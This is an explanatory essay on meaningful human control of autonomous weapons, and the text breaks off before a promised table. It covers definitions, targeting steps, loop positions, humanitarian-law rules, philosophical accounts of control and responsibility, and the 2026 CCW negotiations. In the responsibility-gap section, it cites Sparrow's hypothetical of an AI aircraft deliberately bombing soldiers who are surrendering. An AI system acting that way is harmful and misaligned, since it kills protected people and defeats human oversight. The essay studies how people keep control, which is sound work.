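# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, and when to trust or question the machine

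## What autonomous weapons are and what people are asked to control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human action. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to shoot down missiles heading for its ships. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now allows software to pick out targets in busier and faster-moving surroundings, and Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places.

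Most governments hold that people must keep control over how autonomous weapons use force, a requirement usually called meaningful human control. In practice, much of that control consists of repeatedly deciding whether to act on the machine's output or challenge it.

### The definition

The nearest thing to an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system is in a report adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states joined the agreement. Paragraph 25 of the group's report characterises such a system as one or more weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging [attacking]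 a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Just before the adoption, the chair stated the group's understanding that "capable" refers to what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, a gun with a fully automatic mode would seem to qualify even if its crew normally fires it by hand.

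The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves chosen the target, or a specific group of targets such as a particular enemy formation, because the weapon is then only carrying out their choice. If they have named a category ("tanks of this type") and the system selects which objects in that category to attack, it is an autonomous weapon.

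States still argue over parts of this wording, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a similar lack of agreement in the United States. Anyone who supervises these systems also faces the difficulty that a weapon may be spread across a network, with one sensor detecting a target, a computer elsewhere confirming it and a third unit firing. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, that the parts that make up "the weapon" can then change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to say beforehand what they will be.

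Remotely piloted drones are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons, but a person flies the drone from a distance and releases its weapons. Bode and Huelss contrast this with an autonomous weapon, which uses data from its own sensors to navigate and potentially to target, with no human input. An observer can learn very little from the airframe, since the same aircraft could be either, depending on its software.

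The other is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery and marks them for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data before it flags a possible target, checking, for instance, that a suspect phone number is at a given address. Neither system fires weapons, and a person makes at least one decision between the system's output and any use of force.

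Sari observes that in some cases that human decision remains open, while in others the operator does little more than confirm. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not substantively in control. A decision-support system can therefore raise the same problem of trust as an autonomous weapon, even though the law treats only the latter as a weapon.

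### One attack, step by step

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. A person or machine has to find it, identify it, select it over other possible targets, approve the attack, engage the radar and assess the result. Military doctrine divides the work more finely. For urgent targets, NATO forces follow the steps "find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess". For planned attacks, they use a slower six-phase cycle that narrows a large pool of candidates to a short list.

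In the planned version, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which sorts of target planners may consider. Analysts locate and describe the radar and put it on a list of candidates. Reviewers check how accurate and recent the intelligence is, then whether the radar is a lawful target and whether attacking it would fit the rules of engagement, the military's orders on when and how its forces may use force. If the radar passes, it goes on a list of targets or a list of restricted targets; the same review also maintains a no-strike list. Planners rank the radar against other targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Even after approval, the crew that carries out the attack must make a positive identification, which means confirming that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

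Machines can take over many of these tasks. The table compares an attack by people assisted by decision-support software with an attack by the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target).

| Step | People with decision-support software | The Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software scans imagery and signals | The weapon searches its assigned area for radar emissions |
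| Identify | Software classifies the object; an analyst checks | The weapon compares the emission with a library of hostile signatures |
| Select | Software ranks candidates; a person chooses | The weapon commits to an emission that matches |
| Approve | A commander decides on this particular radar | A match counts as approval; the commander decided on the category and the area before launch |
| Engage | A crew fires a weapon | The weapon strikes the radar |
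| Assess | Software and analysts examine the damage | Other sensors and people have to look, because the weapon has destroyed itself |

The row for approval shows the largest change. A person still approves the use of force when a Harpy flies, but does so earlier, and approves attacks on a kind of object in a certain area rather than on a particular radar. The core of the description in *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British weapons policy group Article 36, is that the people who decide on the attack do not set the specific time and place at which force will be used.

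At that moment, a target profile stands in for their judgement. The profile is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) reduces the process to a chain in which sensors produce data, the system analyses the data, and force follows if the analysis meets certain conditions, all within an "envelope" of time and space in which no person intervenes. The weapon responds to a pattern of heat, shape or radio emission, and how well the profile fits the conditions that day determines whether the source of the pattern is what the commander had in mind.

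Sari thinks it is unrealistic, for now, to expect a weapon to take over the whole sequence, from first search to legal validation. Artificial intelligence assists at every stage of targeting, but no existing system runs all the stages together, even at headquarters, where computing power and data are most plentiful. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved especially hard to automate. The case people most often cite against this view is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition. A UN panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability and reported that forces in Libya used it against retreating fighters in March 2020. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets on board. Real autonomous weapons take over the last part of the sequence and rely on earlier work by people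 or other machines.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers call the sequence from detection to attack a loop, and they sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to it.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. The American HARM missile, in its standard use, is a fairly typical example. An operator selects a particular enemy radar and fires, and the missile homes in on that radar's emissions, using its sensor only to improve its aim. The US Department of Defense classes weapons that engage only operator-selected targets as semi-autonomous.

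With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx works this way in its automatic mode. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the cycle. Such weapons still count as autonomous under the 2012 US definition, quoted in Conn (2016), which expressly includes human-supervised systems whose operators can intervene. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives reasons why older defensive systems have been comparatively easy to supervise. Their users are in the same place as the weapon, so they notice when the situation changes and can switch the weapon off. The target profile is also simple (projectiles in the sky), and an operator can more or less understand what will trigger an attack.

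Once launched, a weapon with a human out of the loop, such as the Harpy, attacks without waiting for anyone to confirm the attack or object to it.

The HARM and the Harpy both hunt radars by their emissions, but they differ in whether a person or the weapon picks the radar. Sari notes that a homing weapon becomes more like the Harpy if an operator widens its settings so that it may lock on to any member of a class within a search area. "In the loop" therefore describes how a weapon is used at least as much as it describes the hardware.

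### The rules the person has to apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The GGE on LAWS *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that preceded the 2026 report, states that IHL places its obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". Three IHL rules govern nearly every decision to attack.

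Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers also may not target fighters who are surrendering or who are out of action because of wounds or sickness. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. To make these rules workable, the duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, to try to reduce harm to civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

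These duties must be met in order, because a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against the value of destroying an object before knowing that the object is a military objective. This causes no special difficulty when a person sends a weapon after one known radar, but it does when the weapon is sent after a category of objects, since nobody knows at launch which object it will find. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty concerns the actual object and so cannot be completed until the weapon has found it.

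An example from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives Sari's case some support. A civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, which makes it a lawful target, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike arrives. A check at launch would have been correct, but the attack would still hit a civilian bus. The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Their status is much less likely to change, so an early check is likely to stay correct for longer. The restriction helps less with proportionality, because the number of people near a radar can still change.

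### The decision

When a machine reports a lawful target or an incoming threat, the report can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Appropriate reliance: force reaches a lawful target, or the crew stops the incoming missile | Under-reliance: the missile hits the ship and the crew's own comrades die, or an enemy escapes and attacks later |
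| **The machine is wrong** | Wrong acceptance: civilians, wounded or surrendering fighters, or friendly forces come under attack | Appropriate reliance: the person prevents a wrongful attack |

A frequent cause of wrong acceptance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. Roff and Moyes briefly mention this risk, describing it as over-confidence in systems that distorts human judgement. Public debate concentrates on wrong acceptance, as do the three legal rules, which restrain attacks but do not oblige anyone to make one. But rejecting a correct warning can lead to just as many deaths, and the dead will be civilians if the missile was heading for a city.

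"Right" in this table means that the object is a lawful target or a real threat, which is a stricter test than matching the target profile. A sensor that correctly recognises the bus from the ICRC's example has made no technical error, but its output still belongs in the bottom row.

The person deciding whether to accept or reject an output cannot see whether it is correct. They must judge from the output itself, perhaps a confidence score, and whatever else they know about the situation. Always accepting prevents under-reliance but lets every machine error through, while always rejecting blocks those errors but also discards every correct output, which makes the machine pointless. A better policy needs a trust-or-question boundary, which separates outputs that a person may act on directly from those that someone must first check or refuse.

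The table leaves out failures to detect a threat. If a machine misses an incoming missile, its operator has nothing to accept or reject and may assume there is no danger. Similarly, if the machine wrongly labels an attacker as friendly, accepting that label can get people on the operator's own side killed.

A person's position in the loop determines when they accept or reject a target. An operator in the loop decides on each target before the attack. An operator on the loop accepts a target by doing nothing and must act to reject it in the time remaining, which may be a few seconds for a ship under missile attack. A commander who launches a Harpy accepts in advance every match the weapon will make in its area, without seeing any of them.

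## What makes human control meaningful

Accepting a correct output counts as appropriate reliance, but it does not mean the person controlled the attack. Suppose a program scanning drone video classifies a parked truck as a mobile rocket launcher and gives the operator ten seconds to approve a strike. The operator approves with no idea what in the video led the program to choose this truck. The truck is a rocket launcher, no civilians are nearby, and the missile destroys it.

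The main accounts of meaningful human control differ on whether a person controlled that strike. In some, the answer depends on what the operator knew, and in others it depends on the software or on decisions other people made months earlier.

### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on the UK government's policy towards autonomous weapons. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, sets out the paper's demands in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information, including why a particular object has been identified as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Whoever assesses the information and carries out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

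Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this partly to its vagueness, which let states with different positions use the same words, and partly to the chance it gave states to stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also thought the requirement was still "little more than an empty box". The United States instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UN drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

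Roff and Moyes had begun to define meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks. They derive the requirement from two premises: that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that blindly pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue is not control. These premises rule out the two extremes, but Roff and Moyes deliberately left a great deal open in between. They use the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that governments still have to work out what kind of control they need.

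### What the operator has to know

The ten-second operator fails Article 36's original test. The operator took a positive action, and perhaps someone will answer for the strike, but the operator did not know why the program suggested this truck, which is one of the kinds of information the test requires.

Trabucco doubts that the test adds much. The law already requires attackers to gather information about a target, and accountability comes after the attack, so it does not change how the weapon behaves. Requiring a human to act also gives up the speed that made a military want autonomy. This last objection is strong for a gun defending a ship against missiles, but much weaker for an attack on a parked truck.

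Roff and Moyes offer a longer list. In their view, people have more control over a technology when it is predictable, reliable and transparent, and when its user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. Someone must also act while that information is still relevant, with a chance to intervene afterwards, and people must be accountable for the result to some standard. For them, "timely" intervention could take anything from picoseconds to days, and another system could carry it out.

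They are much stricter about where control must sit. Because the duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack, they infer that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level. A general's orders are not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Nobody has settled how large one "attack" can be. It may include several strikes on several objects, and the more widely those objects are scattered, the less the commander is likely to know about each of them.

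The ten-second operator also does badly on this list. The software was opaque to the person using it, and the approval looks very much like the button-press in the second premise. The case would be less clear if the operator knew the area well and had seen the same program identify hundreds of launchers correctly. Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient" predictability, transparency and information, but admit that it may be difficult to specify how much is sufficient. This is the weakest point of their account, since two officers could accept every item on the list and still disagree about whether the ten-second operator had meaningful control.

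### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory from the philosophy of free will, on which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to do it, because the process that governs his behaviour does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well, but the reasons are someone else's.

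Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control. They call the condition about reasons *tracking*. The system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the truck, it comes to this:

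- if the truck were a rocket launcher, the system would report a launcher;
- if the truck were not a rocket launcher, the system would not report one.

Both statements must hold over a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies well, but did so by responding to snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the program that proposed the truck may have responded to the launch tubes, or to a dirt road like those in its training pictures of launchers. If it responded to the road, the tracking condition fails even though the strike hit the right object, because the hit was a matter of luck.

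The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails the condition because these two kinds of understanding are divided between people. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

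Someone other than the operator can meet this requirement, so the ten-second strike could pass. Perhaps a commander studied the program's errors, restricted it to an area where it performs well, and accepts the blame if it fails. If the program also responded to the right features, people had meaningful control over the strike despite the operator's ignorance.

Many readers will find this verdict too generous. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a manager called Herbert, who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited but opaque program. Unknown to Herbert, the program is biased against Black women. The philosophers who devised the case argue that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination, because he could not have known about it. He also cannot explain the rejection, except by saying that the program recommended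 it. The ten-second operator is in much the same position, and would still have been if the truck had been an ambulance.

Kozlovski identifies two further gaps. First, the account does not specify what it takes to "understand" a system. Knowing how it usually behaves may be enough, or the person may need expert knowledge of its internal logic. Second, reasons do not always settle a choice. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they are not exactly equal either, and a system that tracks reasons has nothing to track at that point. Proportionality seems to be a military example, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. If a program recommends one of two defensible attacks, the reasons did not determine its choice, and an operator who checks the facts will not find an error.

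A harder problem is whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack therefore has meaningful control over it. They consider control necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. People in the same chain of command can also want different things. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may follow someone's immediate intention perfectly but fail to serve their more distant purposes. A missile might destroy the launcher, as the operator wished, but also destroy a bridge that had to stay intact under the campaign plan.

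It is also unclear whether control on this account comes in degrees or is all or nothing, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) observes. Some researchers are trying to measure it anyway. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of their experience in partially automated cars with measures of their behaviour. For weapons, feeling in control would be poor evidence of control, since approving a strike may feel the same whether the program responded to the launch tubes or to the road.

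### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), identify three roles for the human. The first is "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. In support, they cite tests in which image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Because people and machines make different mistakes, a person may catch an error even by a machine that performs better on average. The person must also be an "accountability attractor", placed so that a court could hold them criminally responsible, and a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent rather than a machine makes life-and-death decisions.

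Amoroso and Tamburrini think different weapons need different arrangements for human control. They adapt a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and make the top two levels the default. They accept lower levels only as exceptions that states have agreed on internationally.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
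| L2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people already chose during planning; attacks on people or inhabited objects in places without civilians, such as some deserts |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it | Purely defensive systems that fire at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome |
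| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is really a person's |

Each exception would be an if-then rule. The "if" part covers the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level of human control. A weapon that loiters, learns or flies in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of L1 or L2. The Harpy would therefore be unacceptable in its normal use.

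They find some support in the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that could search for targets by itself inside a "kill box" its operator drew. The rules of engagement for Afghanistan did not permit this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The ten-second strike is at L3. It fails because the program found the truck, nobody had chosen it during planning, and no agreed exception applies. The strike also does poorly on the human's roles. The operator could hardly have caught a mistake, could plead ignorance in court, and made the final decision only nominally.

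The levels on this scale, however, describe who does what and not how well they do it. If the program had shown three trucks and the operator had picked one in ten seconds, for no reason the operator could give, the strike would have been at L2 and met the default. An operator who spent twenty minutes checking a single proposal would still be at L3. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with this separately, by requiring training, and software that can explain its proposals in terms people understand. Much of their account depends on that requirement, but in *Filling the Empty Box* they conceded that, without major advances, designers would struggle to provide such explanations for the most advanced systems.

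### Control before the operator sits down

Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, argues that control is spread across the whole targeting process. Lawyers, intelligence analysts, planners and commanders all narrow what may happen before anyone releases a weapon, so an observer who looks only at the last decision misses most of the control people exercise.

Trabucco extends the idea to the whole life of the weapon. In Trabucco's example, a Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco considers it a mistake to ask only whether this operator had meaningful control, because developers set the limits of the software's behaviour, and a campaign planner let the drone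 into that area and authorised it to strike in remote places. The wording on the screen also matters, because an operator may respond differently to "95 per cent likely to be an enemy" than to "5 per cent likely not to be".

On this approach, judging the ten-second strike requires looking at the preparation as well as the ten seconds. If planners had confirmed that only military trucks used that road, and testers had established how often the program was wrong there, the approval was the last step in a well-controlled process. Without that preparation, an extra minute at the console might not have helped much.

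This is surely an accurate description of how armed forces work, but it leaves open how much control is enough. Trabucco calls meaningful human control "a moving target" and expressly does not claim that the stages amount to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a sharper objection to the Dutch government's version, the "wider loop", which holds that commanders can exercise all the necessary control while planning. This may work when commanders know in advance that a target exists and where it is, but it works badly for targets that turn up during the mission, because the state still owes civilians a duty of care after launch and has left itself no way to fulfil it.

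A related proposal is that commanders keep sufficient control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that commanders can have control without being close to the target in space or time, but doubt that following an official procedure gives them the understanding they need. They cite a war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, how vulnerable it is to hacking, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A general may approve the weapon on all these points without being able to assess them.

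### Whether anyone can exercise it

All these accounts assume that a suitable arrangement of people and machines would produce meaningful control. Schwarz doubts this in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), arguing that AI weapons gradually take away a person's ability to act as a moral agent, even when that person formally makes the final decision.

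People make most everyday decisions by fast, automatic reasoning, in which they play down ambiguity and ignore missing evidence. They tend to keep reasoning this way when a computer presents them with a solution. Schwarz grants that training and long experience might counteract this, but the software needs frequent updates, so operators may never work with one version long enough to learn how it behaves.

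Someone who receives a questionable order usually knows something about the commander's background, preferences and biases, and can use that knowledge to judge whether to object. Operators have very little comparable knowledge about an opaque program. They may also have little time to question it. A Phalanx finishes its work in a few seconds, and even when there is more time, a system built to predict and recommend creates a sense of urgency that pushes people towards action.

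By this standard, the ten-second operator did not make a moral decision, and a better screen or a longer checklist would probably not have changed that. Schwarz still considers meaningful human control useful as a legal concept because it can preserve some minimum of human involvement.

The argument is strongest for fast engagements with complex software. It is less convincing for a parked truck, where whoever configured the system chose the ten-second limit and a commander could extend it. Updating the software frequently is also a choice. A military could keep one version in service until its operators had learned how it behaves, although it would then be using older software against an enemy who keeps adapting. These remedies reduce speed and performance, which is perhaps Schwarz's point, but militaries could still adopt them.

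### The responsibility gap

Much of the concern about control is about who can be held responsible for deaths. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known argument that, for some weapons, nobody can. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. If a person did this, it would be a war crime.

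Sparrow argues that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict or control everything that a system that learns from experience will do. Armies already hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, but the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its choices. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not responsible for what they do.

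Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, including those of enemy soldiers. He therefore considers it unethical to use a type of weapon that typically makes this impossible.

The argument applies to fewer weapons than people sometimes suppose. Sparrow thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to long-range artillery, and aimed the argument at much more independent machines. But Sparrow also thinks a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer that turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot is not obviously responsible for the result. The ten-second operator is in the same position as the pilot, and since the argument also covers lawful killings, someone must be able to answer for the deaths of the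 launcher's crew.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives what may be the strongest reply. Sparrow's argument assumes that commanders are not responsible because they lack control over the weapon's choices. Himmelreich proposes that a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
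- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander deciding whether to launch an autonomous weapon controls whether anyone in the area faces a risk of wrongful death from it, even though the commander does not control whether particular soldiers die. Himmelreich argues that control over this risk is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility, as long as not launching was a real option. Someone responsible in this sense may owe an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without necessarily being blameworthy.

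I find no good way around the central point for weapons that a commander is free not to use.

Amoroso and Tamburrini point out a limit. To know that they have this kind of control, commanders must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind in every relevant respect. They often cannot be confident of this when the battlefield is cluttered and changing fast, and a commander who misjudged the situation could claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did.

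According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri answers that a conscientious commander uses such weapons only where the conditions for permissible killing clearly hold, and that a commander who uses them elsewhere is responsible for the harm. This closes the gap by restricting where the weapons are used, and it depends on the same ability to judge the situation beforehand.

Another option is for a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That weakens Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since the officer volunteered. But it does not help the officer understand the weapon, so there would be someone to blame but still no meaningful control under the tracing condition. Making the state pay compensation regardless of fault is also inadequate. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation repairs damage, whereas criminal law condemns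 a wrong, and that neither can replace the other.

### When to question the machine

Most of these accounts explain what control requires but leave readers to work out when an operator should doubt a particular output. The table gives the verdict on the ten-second strike and the advice that each account seems to imply.

| Account | Did people control the strike? | When to question the machine |
|---|---|---|
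| Roff and Moyes | Probably not | When the reason for the proposal is unclear, or the information about the setting is out of date |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly, depending on the software and on people elsewhere in the chain | Mainly before use, by checking what the system responds to |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | By default, always; for a target chosen in planning, when something has changed since |
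| Ekelhof and Trabucco | Possibly, depending on earlier decisions | At every stage, and at the console mainly about what planners could not have known |
| Schwarz | No | Whenever a life is at stake, although the operator will often be unable to |
| Himmelreich | The commander controlled the risk | Before launch, when the situation may differ from the expected one |

The advice conflicts in practice. An operator who followed Roff and Moyes would refuse the strike or ask for more time. One who trusted the earlier stages would look for people near the truck, see none, and approve it.

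These accounts seldom mention the harm that refusing can do. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that rejecting AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces may also leave a commander with dirty hands. If the software is opaque, operators who question every proposal they cannot explain will question all of them. When they have only ten seconds to decide, this amounts to refusing every proposal, and some of the launchers they leave intact will fire.

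The most usable rule in this literature comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of collision-avoidance systems in airliners. In a split-second emergency, the pilot defers to the system by default but may overrule it in certain cases, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding their own system. Pilots also have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard.

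This is a working example of a boundary between trusting and questioning the machine. It gives the pilot a default action and a sign that overrides it, which the pilot can recognise without understanding the software. The equivalent for the operator with ten seconds to decide would be a short list of things to look for in the video, such as people on foot beside the truck or a medical emblem on its roof, any of which would mean withholding approval.

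## What states have agreed about human control

No treaty gives an operator such a list. The closest states have come is a set of non-binding paragraphs about "control and human judgment" in the report that the CCW's expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. The paragraphs confirm that people have to exercise both but contain little guidance on how, partly because negotiators removed several of the most practical measures at the very end.

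### One objection is enough

States have held talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. After each session the chair drafts a report, which the member states adopt by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so any one of the 128 can block it by objecting.

In 2023 the members applied the same rule to a more ambitious task. The experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An element is a building block for some later agreement, and the mandate left open whether that agreement would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group met for thirty days over three years.

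Consensus rules make it easier to delete a clause than to strengthen one. Every state must agree to stronger wording, but a single state can get a clause removed by holding out if the others prefer a weak report to none, as most evidently do. On 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that morning's meeting, Switzerland warned that any further deletion could put the whole package in jeopardy. Brazil called further dilution untenable. Both countries still joined the consensus after negotiators cut more measures before the next evening.

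### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 has two main paragraphs on human control. According to one, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law, and IHL in particular. The other lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
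- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, which includes limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
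- operation inside a defined perimeter, and only against military objects.

"Is needed" expresses a condition for using the weapon lawfully, while "should" is only a recommendation, and the list is expressly not exhaustive. A government could therefore accept that human control is needed and claim to provide it in a way not on the list.

Other parts of the draft deal more directly with when to trust a machine. States were to train personnel in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances, provide interfaces that people can understand, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The draft does not specify which target proposals an operator should accept, but the training and interface would give the operator a basis for deciding.

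### July and early September

The chair then turned the rolling text into a draft report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 7 July 2026. In its August working paper, the ICRC praised the draft's four measures on human judgement and control as practical guidance and warned states not to lose that level of detail. One measure, the restriction to military objects, had already been removed. The ICRC asked states to restore it as a limit to objects that are military by nature, and to ban autonomous weapons triggered by people's presence or proximity.

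The July draft was stronger than the December text in one way. It required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the December text uses none of those words. The ICRC considered the requirements on predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. For example, the operator with ten seconds to approve a strike on a truck could do little with the program's proposal, because the operator did not know when the program tended to be wrong.

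In den Bosch explained the next round of changes on 3 September, in the meeting that the United Nations transcribed. He had deleted a paragraph on, among other things, manufacturing weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because he saw no acceptable verb for it. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that already bind states. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

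He also changed the requirement that states ensure people understand the weapon. Because he thought this was difficult to guarantee, states would only have to ensure that people *could* understand it. This is close to the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for whom it is enough that someone is in a position to understand the system. It is also much easier to meet, since an armed force could satisfy it by providing a good manual, even if the operator had never read it.

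The paragraphs on human control went to an informal meeting that evening, so the formal record does not show who asked for which change. Austria said afterwards that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed partly fundamental changes at the last minute.

### What survived

The following week, delegates met to prepare for the CCW's review conference in November and described what they had just adopted. Their accounts are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

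The central requirement survived, and In den Bosch described it as one of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", together with a specification of how people exercise them. The legal scope had caused some difficulty in an earlier debate, where Panama supported wording that went beyond international humanitarian law, arguing that other branches of law also apply in armed conflict. According to Italy, the adopted report recognises that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which would allow a commander to do so by setting limits before launch.

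The table matches the measures by content, since the paragraph numbers moved from one draft to the next.

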